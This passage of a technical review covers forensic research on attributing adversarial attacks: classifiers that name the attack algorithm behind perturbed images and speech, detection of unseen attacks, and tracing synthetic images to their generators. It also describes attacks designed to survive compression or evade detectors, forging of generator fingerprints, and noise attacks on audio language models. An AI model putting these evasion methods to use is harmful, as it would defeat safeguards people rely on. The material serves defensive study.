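| Attacked image | 54.84% | 15.62 |

Compressed sensing rebuilds a picture from a random sample of its pixels, assuming that a few simple patterns can describe it. Subtracting the rebuilt picture from the attacked image worked no better for identifying the attack algorithm than using the attacked image itself, so the choice of reconstruction method matters.

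Most errors with JPEG involved small values of ε and PGD under an L2 limit. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four more classes of that attack, with limits from 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy with JPEG fell to 72.1%, while accuracy with the true perturbation fell only to 97.2%. They concluded that a classifier is poorly suited to estimating a continuous quantity such as ε and proposed adding regression, which predicts a number instead of a class.

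Nicholson and Emanuele also looked for shortcuts that might explain the results. Each algorithm might push images towards its own set of wrong labels, which the classifier could use to identify the attack, but PGD and Square produced nearly the same wrong labels. The classifier might also have measured only how much each attack had degraded the image. They found no obvious grouping by attack in two measures of image quality, but say that this doesn't rule out the explanation. The amount of noise must have some relevance in their test, because it is set by ε, which is also part of the class.

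### How the picture hides the trace

In both comparisons, a classifier given the true perturbation identified the attack algorithm correctly at least 94% of the time, while one given only the image did so less than 60% of the time. The algorithm's signature is in the perturbation, and the image content makes it harder to detect. The same gap appears in speech between classifiers given the perturbation and those given only the recording.

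At test time, REDRL and JPEG subtraction both start from the attacked image alone, so they can't add information to it. If a classifier reaches 85% or 94% accuracy after this processing, the trace was already in the image, and the classifier given only the unprocessed image did not detect it.

The perturbation's size is one reason for that failure, but its shape also matters. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compares the edges in each attack's perturbations with the edges in the images. CW and DeepFool perturbations follow the outlines in the image, while FGSM and PGD perturbations look more like random noise. A perturbation that follows outlines sits where the image already varies most, and where a filter such as the Laplacian removes the least of the original image. This fits the results on Tiny ImageNet, where Souri and colleagues' image-only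 classifier recognised 89% of PGD attacks but only 53% of DeepFool attacks and about a quarter of CW attacks. It may also explain why Dotter and colleagues' classifier recognised FGSM so easily and confused the other two algorithms.

The size of the gap depends on the experiment. Goebel and colleagues reached 92.8% on 13 classes from unfiltered images, while Nicholson and Emanuele reached 54.8% on 17. Goebel and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD, which both leave noise-like traces, and started from a classifier already trained on ImageNet. Nicholson and Emanuele's classifiers started from random weights, and their results from images varied so widely that some runs must have done far better than others. The 54.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what the best image-only classifier could do.

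### More settings and fewer examples

Treating every combination of algorithm, victim model and setting as a separate class soon becomes unworkable. Guo and colleagues point out that three algorithms, five victim models and 20 values of one setting already make 300 classes, and that five algorithms and eight victim models would make 800. When they trained a single classifier on the 300 classes with ImageNet pictures, it was right 61.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% for guessing. Accuracy varied widely by algorithm, with 94.2% for FGSM, 63.5% for PGD and 26.1% for CW.

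They replaced it with MTAA, a multi-task network with a separate output for each question. Two outputs name the algorithm and the victim, and a third estimates the setting as a number, as Nicholson and Emanuele also proposed. This estimate takes the predicted algorithm into account because some attacks have no ε. Another part of the network learns to separate the perturbation from the picture, using the intermediate outputs of an image network instead of pixels. During training, the system adjusts the weight of each task according to how uncertain that task's results are.

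On ImageNet, MTAA identified the algorithm correctly 99.78% of the time and the victim 97.84% of the time. Separate networks of the same type for each task scored 98.68% and 94.72%, so most of the accuracy did not depend on combining the tasks. With clean images added as a fourth class, MTAA still scored 99.81% on the algorithm. This matters because any detector will sometimes flag a clean image as an attack.

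The perturbations were very strong, however. For FGSM and PGD, ε ranged from 10 to 200 pixel levels, so the weakest attack was stronger than the strongest L∞ attack in Nicholson and Emanuele's test, and the strongest would be obvious to anyone. The root-mean-square error in estimating the attack setting was 6.79. That is small compared with the error of about 58 that always guessing the middle value would give for FGSM and PGD, but it would be too large to distinguish a limit of 4 from a limit of 8. The figure also mixes units, because the setting for CW was its confidence, which controls how far the wrong label's score must exceed the others and isn't measured in pixel levels.

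Sun, Zhang and colleagues later extended the multi-task approach in *Multi-task adversarial attribution method based on hierarchical structure*, again to recover the algorithm and the victim model.

All these classifiers learned from hundreds or thousands of examples per class, while DARPA wanted systems that needed very few. Moayeri and Feizi (2021), in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, tested this case using SimCLR, an image network trained without labels to give similar outputs for different versions of the same picture. SimCLR turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and Moayeri and Feizi trained only a linear classifier, which needs little data, on those numbers.

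The eight attacks tested on ImageNet pictures included some that shift pixels sideways or change colours, so the perturbation is less like added noise. Random guessing would score 12.5%. The classifier reached 27.1% with five examples of each attack and just over 40% with 25. A network given standard labelled training scored 7.7 and 11.8 points lower, respectively. An accuracy of 40% is too low to settle which attack was used on one image, but an investigator with several images from the same source could combine the results.

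### Known attacks and unknown ones

For known attacks, accuracy is now high when the perturbation is strong or the input is simple. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) studies systems that detect intrusions in network traffic, where there is no image content to obscure the perturbation. Its classifier separated eight attack types with 97% accuracy. It distinguished DeepFool, FGSM, PGD and a black-box attack called ZOO almost perfectly, while the two versions of CW were among the harder ones to identify, as they had been in images. For faint attacks on photographs, Nicholson and Emanuele's 85% remains the more realistic figure, and it applies to a single undefended victim model.

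All these results come from closed-set tests. The traffic study warns that its 97% does not show that the classifier could handle unseen attacks. Dotter and colleagues deliberately left out an "unknown" class so they could first establish whether any signal existed, and Nicholson and Emanuele left unknown attacks to later research. Goebel and colleagues came closest to testing them, but they held out new settings of FGSM and PGD rather than a new algorithm.

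Choi and colleagues describe an attacker by what the attacker believes about the model, which changes the attacker can make, and what the attacker wants to achieve, rather than choosing from a list of known algorithms. Their system, SHERLOC, searches for values of these that would have produced the observed attacks. It does not require earlier examples of the attack, but it does require the benign inputs, which reveal the true perturbations, and the general mathematical form of the attacker's problem. They tested it on linear and polynomial models with at most a few dozen inputs, which are far simpler than image networks.

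SHERLOC's results suggest that a defender doesn't need to identify the attack correctly. In one test on handwritten digits, its estimate of what the attacker believed about the model was hardly better than the starting assumption. Yet a defence based on that estimate achieved 95% to 97% of the improvement that full knowledge of the attacker would have given.

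## Attacks on speech systems and the problem of unknown attacks, 2021 to 2024

None of the image experiments described so far tested a classifier on an attack algorithm missing from its training data. From 2021, DARPA's team at Johns Hopkins ran this test on speech recordings. A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, 16,000 per second in these experiments, and an attacker can add a perturbation δ to it as to an image. The attacks targeted three kinds of system: speaker classification, which picks a voice from a fixed list; speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings have the same voice; and speech recognition, which transcribes the words.

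### Attack signatures built like voiceprints

Villalba and colleagues borrowed their method from speaker recognition. An x-vector network turns a recording of any length into a fixed number of values. It computes a description of each short slice of sound, then takes the mean and standard deviation of those descriptions over the whole recording. The last layers use these statistics to identify the speaker. After training, researchers discard these layers and keep the values that fed into them, called the x-vector. Recordings of one person should have similar x-vectors even if the training data didn't include that person, so the method doesn't need a complete list of speakers.

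Villalba and colleagues hoped the same would hold for attacks. They kept the architecture but trained the network to identify the attack instead of the speaker. The attack signature was a list of ten numbers, compared with 256 for their speaker network.

The recordings came from VoxCeleb2, a collection of celebrities' speech taken from YouTube. The team attacked one speaker-classification network with FGSM, an iterated FGSM, PGD under L1, L2 and L∞ limits, and CW in its L0, L2 and L∞ versions. They drew the settings at random, with ε varying by a factor of 10,000, so that the network trained to identify attacks couldn't associate each algorithm with one fixed strength. They discarded attacks that didn't change the victim network's answer. The eight attacks and the benign recordings made nine classes, so random guessing would score 11%.

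The network named 90.2% of the test recordings correctly, including 98.8% of the benign ones. Most of the trouble came from PGD under an L2 limit. The network labelled 42.7% of these attacks correctly and 46.5% as PGD under an L1 limit. (The text of the paper gives the second figure as 33%, but that matches its results for speaker verification.)

How the team measured perturbation size may explain the confusion. To compare recordings of different lengths, they divided the L1 size by the number of samples, n, and the L2 size by √n. If δ changes every sample by the same amount a, its L1 size is na and its L2 size is a√n, so both scaled measures equal a and the two limits allow the same perturbation. PGD spreads its changes over the whole recording, which probably keeps the L1 and L2 versions close to this case. An L∞ limit caps the change to each sample separately and leaves many changes exactly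 at the limit, which is easier to recognise.

A second network, trained to identify only the type of limit, was right 90.7% of the time. Its signatures for L2 attacks formed two separate clusters, one for CW and one for PGD, and the PGD cluster overlapped with the signatures for L1 attacks. The trace an attack leaves therefore seems to depend more on the algorithm than on the limit.

A third network estimated how faint the perturbation was, measured as the ratio of the speech's power to the perturbation's. Its classes were 10 decibels apart, each step a tenfold change in the ratio, and most predictions were correct or one class off. At 60 decibels, where the speech has a million times the power of the perturbation, the network labelled 20% of the attacks benign. However, few attacks succeed at that level, and the test set held only 316, compared with 3,475 at 40 decibels.

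### Moving to other systems

The first network was trained only on attacks against speaker classification, but it also worked on attacks against speaker verification. Its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 84.6%, and the pattern of errors was similar.

The original classifier was 5% accurate on attacks against speech recognition and labelled about half of them benign. The team then kept the signatures but fitted a new, simple classifier to 100 examples from speech recognition. This raised accuracy to 50% across five classes, compared with 20% for guessing. The new classifier recognised only 31% of the benign recordings and mistook the rest for attacks. Without the benign class, accuracy was 60%.

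The cause of the failure is unclear because several things changed at once in this test. The victim was a different kind of network, and the recordings were audiobooks instead of YouTube clips. The attack software also differed, since the team wrote its own code for the attacks on speaker recognition but used a public toolbox for those on speech recognition. RED counts software as part of the toolchain, so it would be encouraging for RED if the software caused the failure, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

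The estimates of faintness transferred much better. For attacks between 0 and 40 decibels, more than 88% of the estimates were within 10 decibels of the true value. Loudness is a simpler property than the algorithm, and a network can measure it with little information about how the attacker computed δ.

### Two recordings, one attack?

Attack verification means deciding whether two recordings carry the same attack. Villalba and colleagues tested this on unfamiliar attacks by leaving all three CW versions out of the training data. They compared pairs of signatures using a statistical model of how much signatures vary within one attack and between different attacks.

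When both recordings carried known attacks, the equal error rate (EER) was 12.6%. When both carried CW attacks, it was 41.5%, not far from the 50% expected by chance. The EER was somewhat lower when the task was only to decide whether the two attacks used the same type of limit, at 7.8% for known attacks and 36.6% for unknown ones.

Since CW was the only unknown algorithm, the "different" pairs in the second test consisted of two versions of CW. Two unrelated new algorithms might be easier to tell apart. But the recordings did contain information that distinguished the versions, even though a network that had never seen CW did not extract it. When the network had trained on all the versions, it mistook CW with an L0 limit for another version of CW in only 0.3% of cases.

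The team also tried to decide whether a recording carries a new attack at all. For each known attack i, the statistical model gives a ratio rᵢ, which is how many times likelier the recording's signature is if it belongs with that attack than if it does not. The score for novelty averages these ratios over the N known attacks:

score = −log( (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N )

If the ratios for two known attacks are 0.1 and 0.3, the average is 0.2 and the score is 1.6, which suggests a new attack. If the ratios are 0.1 and 19.9, the average is 10 and the score is −2.3, because the recording closely matches the second attack.

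The EER was 19% when every test recording carried an attack. When the test also included benign recordings, which count as a known class, the EER rose to 37.3%.

### Estimating the perturbation first

In *AdvEst*, the Johns Hopkins team tried to improve all three results by removing the speech before computing the signature, much as REDRL had done for images. Ordinary speech denoisers were a poor fit because their designers had tuned them to environmental noise such as traffic and chatter, so the team trained a conditional generative adversarial network. Its generator takes an attacked recording and produces a cleaned version. Its discriminator tries to tell cleaned versions from benign recordings, and the generator learns to fool it. A further loss compares the frequency content of the cleaned version with that of the true benign recording. Subtracting the cleaned version from the attacked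 recording gives an estimate of δ.

The team compared four ways of training and testing the signature network. In the table, the first results column shows accuracy and the others show EERs, all in per cent. The unseen attacks are again the three versions of CW. For the tests on new attacks, the team also left these out of the denoiser's training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Naming known attacks | Same attack? Known | Same attack? Unseen | New attack? Without benign | New attack? With benign |
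|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Recording | 92.23 | 8.88 | 36.53 | 21.36 | 42.86 |
| True δ | True δ | 96.26 | 5.03 | 26.17 | 17.04 | 39.43 |
| Estimate | Estimate | 90.79 | 5.14 | 40.77 | 20.75 | 41.45 |
| True δ | Estimate | 96.30 | 5.14 | 29.01 | 9.06 | 37.99 |

The last row is the team's proposed method. It needs the true perturbation only for training, when the researchers have both versions of every recording because they made the attacks themselves. For known attacks, it cut errors by about half compared with using the recording alone. Accuracy rose by about four points, far less than the almost 37 points that the true perturbation added to Souri and colleagues' accuracy on CIFAR-10 images. The speech classifier had less to gain because it already did well with the recording alone.

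Training the signature network on estimated perturbations gave worse accuracy than using no denoiser. The team attributed this to the estimates being poorer than the true perturbations, but that doesn't explain why the same estimates worked so well at test time. One possible cause is that the denoiser and the signature network were trained on the same recordings. A denoiser usually does better on recordings it was trained on, so the signature network may have learned from estimates unlike those used in the test.

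AdvEst also improved attack verification, but not enough to make searching for a new attack practical. Suppose an investigator compares one recording containing a new attack with 1,000 others, ten of which contain the same attack. At an EER of 29%, the investigator would find about seven of the ten, along with about 287 false matches. For a known attack, with an EER of 5.14%, the investigator would find nine or ten, along with about 51 false matches.

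### What an error rate of 9% means in use

The AdvEst abstract reports that the method detects unknown attacks with an EER of about 9%. That figure applies only if a separate step has already removed every benign recording. When the test includes benign recordings, the EER is 38%.

Suppose that, of 10,000 recordings, 100 carry known attacks and 10 carry a new one. If a perfect detector passes on only the 110 attacks, a system with an EER of 9% finds about nine of the ten new attacks and mislabels about nine of the known ones as new. An analyst could easily check those eighteen recordings. Without the perfect detector, the system has an EER of 38%, so it finds about six of the new attacks and raises roughly 3,800 false alarms.

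There is also no clear progress on the harder version of the task. AdvEst's 38% is better than the 43% the team got when it reran the older method, but the 2021 paper had reported 37.3% with the same attacks held out.

The team explains that unknown attacks are easily confused with benign recordings. CW was also the stealthiest attack they used, so a network that never trained on it may well detect little in the signal. Stealth probably explains only part of the confusion, because the EER was 39% even with true perturbations. A benign recording has a true perturbation of zero, so if the team used that value in the test, separating benign recordings from attacks should have been trivial. Part of the problem may therefore come from the signatures, or from the score that averages over the known classes.

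The 9% EER is also odd because the system did worse, at 17%, with the true perturbation than with the estimate. The team could only speculate about the reason. Denoisers tend to work well on the kinds of noise they were trained on and badly on others, so this one may have distorted CW perturbations in a way that set them apart from the known attacks. If so, the system was detecting the denoiser's failure, and it might miss a new algorithm whose perturbations resemble PGD's, because the denoiser would handle them well. Testing this would require several different unknown algorithms, and the team used only CW.

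### Detecting the attack and naming the victim

The 9% figure assumes a perfect detector, but real detectors make errors. In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) used AdvEst's denoiser to train a network to separate attacked recordings from benign ones. Its equal error rate was 6.3% with eight known attacks on one victim model, and 8.9% with four attacks on four victim models.

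They then left each of the four attacks out of the training data in turn and tested the detector on benign recordings and the missing attack. The EER was 4.5% for FGSM, 5.1% for PGD with an L∞ limit, 9.5% for PGD with an L2 limit and 14.7% for CW with an L2 limit. The first three attacks are closely related, so the detector still trained on similar attacks when one of them was left out, but this was not true for CW. A result for an "unknown" attack therefore depends heavily on the other attacks in the training data, and the CW figure is probably the best guide to how the detector would perform on a really new algorithm.

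In the example with 10,000 recordings, a detector with an EER of 14.7% would miss one or two of the ten new attacks and pass on about 1,450 benign recordings. A system for finding new attacks would then receive mostly benign recordings, the kind of input that raised its EER from 9% to 38%.

Still, the detector did much better on CW than the novelty score had when benign recordings were included. Detecting that someone has tampered with a recording seems easier than detecting that the method is new.

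Joshi and colleagues also tried a different architecture for classifying attacks, without the denoiser or benign recordings. Overall accuracy on the eight attacks hardly changed, from 86.5% to 84.8%. The new network recognised more of the PGD attacks with an L2 limit (54% instead of 42%) but fewer of those with an L1 limit (74% instead of 92%). The change mostly moved the boundary between these two classes, which neither network could separate.

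The study's main novelty was its attempt to identify the victim model, which researchers began trying to do for images in 2023. Joshi and colleagues attacked four speaker-recognition networks with the same four algorithms, producing 127,261 attacked recordings, and trained a classifier to identify which network each attack had targeted. The classifier was right 72.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

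| Victim model | Correctly identified | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 92.0% | LightResNet34 (4.7%) |
| LightResNet34 | 81.1% | ResNet34 (12.2%) |
| ResNet34 with squeeze-excitation | 59.5% | ResNet34 (23.9%) |
| ResNet34 | 54.7% | LightResNet34 (24.5%) |

Three of the four networks are variants of one design, ResNet34, and nearly all the errors are confusions among them. If the classifier only had to distinguish ECAPA-TDNN from the ResNet34 variants, it would be right about 96% of the time. That would be less useful to an investigator than identifying the exact network, but it could narrow the search for the model an attacker used as a substitute. The study had only one trained copy of each network, so it can't show whether the classifier recognises a design or the particular weights of that copy. All the attackers had full access to the victim model, and Joshi and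 colleagues left black-box attacks and adaptive attackers, who know the forensic method, to later work.

### Compressed files

The Johns Hopkins experiments used attacked recordings as the attack software produced them. Real recordings are often compressed, and some attackers play theirs through a loudspeaker into a microphone. Later studies have measured how compression and playback affect the attack, which gives some idea of how much of its trace remains.

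*MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) found that MP3 reduced a speech recogniser's errors on attacked recordings but increased them on recordings with ordinary background noise, so compression removes part of δ. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026), Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan attacked Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, with PGD, which raised the share of words it got wrong from 5% to 38%. Random noise within the same limit had no such effect, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern, not its size. Compressing the attacked recordings with MP3 or Opus, another common format, cut the error rate to 19–20%. Neural codecs, which rebuild the sound from a learned set of building blocks, cut it to 9–11%.

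If compression disrupts the pattern that misleads the recogniser, it probably also weakens the signature, though not necessarily by the same amount. Nicholson and Emanuele's method for images collects what JPEG removes, so an investigator who receives an already compressed file can no longer collect that part.

Attackers can design perturbations to survive compression. In 2018, *Audio Adversarial Examples* described attacks that survived MP3 but added about 15 decibels more distortion, which means perturbations more than five times as large in amplitude. Prescott and colleagues found that an attacker who optimised through a smoothed copy of a neural codec caused many more errors than one who ignored the codec, especially at stronger compression settings. Such attacks might help an investigator, because a larger perturbation that survives compression should leave more to analyse. But their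 signatures would probably differ from that of plain PGD, so a classifier would have to be trained on them separately.

### Attacks played through a loudspeaker

Playing a recording aloud changes it much more, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all alter the sound. The investigator no longer receives simply the benign recording plus δ. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, measured the effect with three loudspeakers and three phones in a soundproof studio. Before playback, PGD attacks on two speaker-verification networks, RawNet and ECAPA, always succeeded. After playback, the success rate fell to 33.5% against RawNet but stayed at 100% against ECAPA. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' inputs, since playback disturbs the raw samples used by RawNet more than the frequency features used by ECAPA, which are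 modelled on human hearing. When they simulated playback while computing the attack, the success rate against RawNet rose to 66.9%.

The same study shows another difficulty with recognising unknown attacks. A detector can mistake harmless but unfamiliar audio, such as speech recorded in a noisy room, for an attack. The study's detector was trained only on benign speech and reported anything unusual as an attack. Its EER was 11.2%. It raised false alarms on 2.6% of benign audiobook recordings but on 19.9% of benign YouTube clips, even though the researchers had used YouTube clips to adapt it. A simpler version trained only on audiobooks raised false alarms on 65.7% of the YouTube clips.

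*FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds noise, echo and other distortions to a recording and checks how much the speaker-recognition system's output changes. Adversarial examples are fragile, so the output changes more for them than for benign recordings. This method avoids modelling either attacks or ordinary speech. Its headline accuracy of 98.7% over five attack algorithms counts an attack as handled if it fails by itself, even when the detector misses it. The detector flagged 86% to 94% of attacks, depending on the task, and wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of benign recordings.

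The headline measure also stayed above 96% for attacks played through a loudspeaker and recorded on phones. Playback accounts for some of this, since at least 95% of the attacks failed without any detector when background noise was at 60 decibels. The measure fell to 84% in the worst case against attackers who designed their attacks around the detector. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), a paper on defending speech recognition, describes earlier detectors in general as vulnerable to such attackers.

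FraudWhistler can detect attacks from unfamiliar algorithms because it uses nothing that distinguishes one algorithm from another. That is sensible for a bank that only has to reject a caller, but RED needs those differences to recover how an attack was made.

None of these studies tested whether a classifier could still identify the attack after compression or playback. The data for such a test exist, since Wang, Lei and colleagues' collection of about 630,000 recordings has labels for the attack, the victim model, the loudspeaker and the phone. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tested attacks on audio language models, which take spoken input. Noise reduction left 70% of attacks working when applied to the original file, but none when applied to a version re-recorded on a phone, which suggests that playback makes a perturbation easier to destroy.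 *Perceptible or Not?* (2026) found that changes to synthetic speech that listeners could hardly hear made it much harder to identify the generator.

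## Inferring the generator behind synthetic media, from 2021

When an attacker generates a whole picture, video or voice, there is no benign input to separate from a perturbation. The tool produced every pixel or sample, so it can leave a trace throughout. Researchers call this trace a fingerprint, by analogy with the marks that cameras leave in photographs.

### Why generators leave fingerprints

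Small manufacturing faults make each camera sensor leave its own faint noise pattern in every photograph it takes. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues, 2018) found that generative adversarial networks (GANs) leave similar patterns in the pictures they generate. A GAN trains a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures, against a second network that tries to tell those pictures from real ones.

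Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) explained the source of the pattern in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*. A trained generator passes every picture through the same long series of fixed filters, so all its pictures share some statistical regularities. Training produces different filters each time because the result depends on the random starting weights.

They trained four GAN designs on photographs of faces and again on photographs of bedrooms. A classifier then sorted images into five classes, one for each GAN and one for real photographs. It was right 99.4% of the time for faces and 98.6% for bedrooms. Marra and colleagues' method, which treats the fingerprint as camera noise, reached 86.6% for faces and 67.8% for bedrooms.

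The classifier could also tell apart ten copies of a single design that differed only in their starting weights, with 99.1% accuracy on faces. It did equally well when the copies had different training sets, even though some sets differed by only one image in 100,000. As a check, Yu and colleagues trained two copies with the same data and starting weights, and the classifier could not distinguish them. Each set of trained weights therefore has its own fingerprint, even when the design is the same.

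Noise and JPEG compression each cut accuracy on the ten copies to about 9%, which is chance level for eleven classes (the ten copies plus real photographs). Further training on images altered in the same way raised accuracy to 93% for noise and 88% for JPEG. The fingerprint had survived, but the classifier needed examples of the alteration to detect it. With several alterations combined, accuracy recovered only to 73%.

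### Inferring the design of an unfamiliar generator

A classifier like this can only choose among the generators in its training data. In *Reverse Engineering of Generative Models*, Asnani, Yin and colleagues (2021) tried to describe a generator that was missing from their training data. They used its images to predict its architecture, such as the number of layers, and the loss functions used to train it, a task they called model parsing. Facebook AI's *Reverse engineering generative models from a single deepfake image* compares this to recognising the parts of a car's engine by sound, even if the listener has never heard that car. DARPA paid for part of the work under agreement HR00112090131.

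Asnani and colleagues collected 1,000 images from each of 116 generators. Of these generators, 81 were GANs and six were adversarial attacks, which the researchers counted as generators for simplicity. From the published papers, they recorded 25 settings for each generator: nine numbers, such as how many layers it had; six choices, such as the type of normalisation; and whether the developers had used each of ten losses. Later papers count 37 settings, apparently because they treat every option within the six choices as a separate yes-or-no setting.

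The first of two networks takes an image and returns an estimated fingerprint F of the same size. Nobody knows what a generator's true fingerprint looks like, so there are no correct answers to train on. The network instead learns to give F the properties that earlier researchers had observed in fingerprints, by minimising

0.05 · ‖F‖² + 0.001 · ‖low(S)‖² − 0.1 · max(high(S)) + ‖S − Sᵀ‖²

Here S is the Fourier transform of the fingerprint F, which describes F as a sum of coarse and fine waves. Minimising ‖F‖² keeps the fingerprint faint. The low(S) term suppresses coarse waves, which carry most of a picture's content. A pattern that repeats across the image produces a strong peak among the fine waves, which the max(high(S)) term rewards. The last term makes the horizontal and vertical patterns similar, because Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged.

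The second network uses F to predict the 25 settings. Asnani and colleagues first sorted the training generators into groups with similar settings. One part of the network predicts the typical settings of the group, and another predicts how this generator differs from them. If the group averages 40 layers and the predicted difference is −6, the network predicts 34 layers. When a setting is a choice among options, each part predicts an option, and another small network sets the weight given to each prediction.

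They trained on 104 generators and tested on the other 12, repeating this with four different sets of 12. The table gives the average error for the numerical settings, each scaled from 0 to 1, and F1 scores for the rest. F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

| Method | Error, numbers | F1, choices | F1, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.149 | 0.718 | 0.813 |
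| No constraints on the fingerprint | 0.170 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| No grouping of generators | 0.161 | 0.607 | 0.687 |
| Always the average or commonest value | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.751 |
| Trained on shuffled settings | 0.184 | 0.529 | 0.636 |

For the last row, they gave each generator settings from other generators, which removes any real connection between images and design. The full method clearly beats that version, so the images carry some information about the design. For numerical settings, though, it is only slightly better than always guessing the average. The generators have between 5 and 95 layers, so an error of 0.149 would mean about 13 layers, compared with 15 for guessing the average. The constraints on the fingerprint added less than 0.02 to either F1 score, less than the variation between the four test sets.

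Asnani and colleagues suggest that practical use would require an error below 0.1 and an F1 above 0.9. They based these thresholds on the two most similar generators in their collection, which differ in 2 of 15 architecture settings. Their main results don't reach either threshold. In a separate test on face generators, the error fell from 0.215 with one image to 0.151 with ten, and using more than ten helped little.

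The predictions may be more useful for linking images than for describing a generator. One can compare the predicted settings of two images to decide whether they came from the same source, even if the predictions are wrong, as long as they are consistent. Asnani and colleagues' method did this with 80.6% accuracy when half the generators in the test were new to it.

Guo, Asnani and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network*, enlarged the collection to 140 generators, adding diffusion models, among others. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step. The new method uses relations between settings; for example, networks with more layers tend to have more parameters. On the larger collection, it cut the error in numerical settings from 0.139 to 0.120 and raised F1 from 0.730 to 0.795 for choices and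 from 0.805 to 0.846 for losses. Diffusion models may have made the choices easier to predict because, as Guo and colleagues point out, these models have very similar architectures.

The new method correctly judged whether two images share a source 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% for HiFi-Net. Guo and colleagues had trained HiFi-Net to name the known generators, then used its internal features to match images. It did about as well as the others on known generators but much worse on new ones, so learning to describe generators seems to transfer better than learning to name them.

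Model parsing needs to be trained on generators whose designs are published. Many commercial generators have unpublished designs, so a test could include their images, but there would be no correct answers to compare the predictions with.

### Naming known image generators

More recent studies mostly identify which generator made an image. The method in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* cuts an image into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, classifies each with a small network, and averages the results. In closed-set tests, its accuracy was 98.9% on images that 25 diffusion models generated from the same captions, and 95.0% on images collected in the wild from 27 open and commercial generators. The strongest of four rival methods scored 62.0% and 57.3%.

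In about 85% of its errors, the classifier confused models from the same family or neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used series of open models. It still told most of the closely related models apart. About ten of the 25 models share an autoencoder, the component that turns a diffusion model's internal representation into pixels.

The study also tested which part of the image spectrum carries the fingerprint. Removing the coarser half left 46% accuracy, while removing the finer half left only 14%. JPEG compression and blurring remove fine detail, so the study trained another version on altered images. That version relied more on coarse detail, kept 83% accuracy without the finer half, and scored 98.0% on unaltered images.

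Each of the 25 models ran with a single configuration, so the test can't show how much of the fingerprint comes from the weights and how much from settings such as the number of denoising steps. In RED, those settings are part of the toolchain, and a user can easily change them.

### A more direct trace than a perturbation

Identifying a perturbation attack from the raw image is much harder than identifying a generator. Nicholson and Emanuele's image-only classifier reached 54.8% with 17 classes, compared with 98.9% with 25 classes for the generators. The two studies used different data and networks, so these figures don't measure the gap exactly. Still, a gap is to be expected, because most of the fine detail in an adversarial example comes from the camera and obscures δ, while the generator itself produces the fine detail in a synthetic picture.

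There is also more to average. A single 64×64-pixel square, 0.4% of a large picture, gave 91.9% accuracy, and four squares gave 97.6%.

Identifying a generator also takes fewer examples than identifying an attack. Moayeri and Feizi's classifier reached about 40% on eight attacks with 25 examples of each. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* kept its network fixed, refitted only the last layer to nine generators from another collection, and reached 72% with ten examples of each and about 50% with one.

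A fingerprint can nevertheless behave like an added signal. The same researchers took the fine detail from a generated image and added it to a flat grey field, or to the coarse part of a real photograph or another generator's image. As they made the added detail stronger, the classifier more often named the generator that the detail came from, whatever the picture showed. This confirms that the classifier does not depend on the picture's subject, and suggests a way to forge a fingerprint. The researchers did not test the classifier against attackers who try to evade it.

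### Finding the edited part of a picture

An attacker may generate only part of a picture, such as one face in a real photograph. Manipulation localisation, which Yao, Guo and colleagues include in RED, is the task of finding that part. The output is a map of the suspected edit, which researchers compare with the true edited area. Plain accuracy is misleading when the edit is small, because if it covers 2% of the pixels, an empty map is 98% correct. A common alternative divides the area that is both marked and edited by the total area that is marked, edited or both. If the edit covers 1,000 pixels and the method marks 1,200, of which 900 are right, the score is 900 / 1,300, or 0.69.

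Classifying a picture square by square is one way to locate an edit, because a region from another generator should get a different label from its surroundings. At the 91.9% accuracy for single squares, about 21 of the 256 squares in a picture 1,024 pixels square would get the wrong label even if nobody had edited it. One odd square would therefore mean little, but a cluster of neighbouring squares with the same unexpected label would be stronger evidence of an edit. The method would find only fairly large edits, and the published tests used only whole generated images. The classifier also has no class for real photographs, so it would need retraining to find a generated face in one.

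Dedicated methods avoid some of these limits. HiFi-Net was built for localisation as well as detection. Guo and colleagues also cite MaLP, a "proactive" method that requires someone to add a protective signal to the photograph before it is edited.

### Unknown generators and fine-tuned copies

Closed-set accuracy is a poor guide to whether an investigator can identify the source of synthetic media when new generators appear every week. According to *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), most open-set studies until recently dealt with GANs or identified only the architecture.

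The classifier that identified 27 generators with 95.0% accuracy did much worse in its five open-set trials, when ten of the generators were missing from its training data. The table shows how often it rejected images from some of the unseen generators when its threshold was set to accept 95% of images from the 17 known ones.

| Unseen generator | Images rejected as unknown |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
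| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| SDXL | 41% |
| SDXL Juggernaut | 18% |
| DALL-E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

On average across the five trials, the classifier rejected about 52% of images from unseen generators and attributed the other 48% to known ones. Some of these mistakes are understandable. Juggernaut is a fine-tuned copy of SDXL, meaning it was trained further on other pictures, and Midjourney 7 was among the known generators when Midjourney 6 was not. The failure on DALL-E 3 has no such obvious cause.

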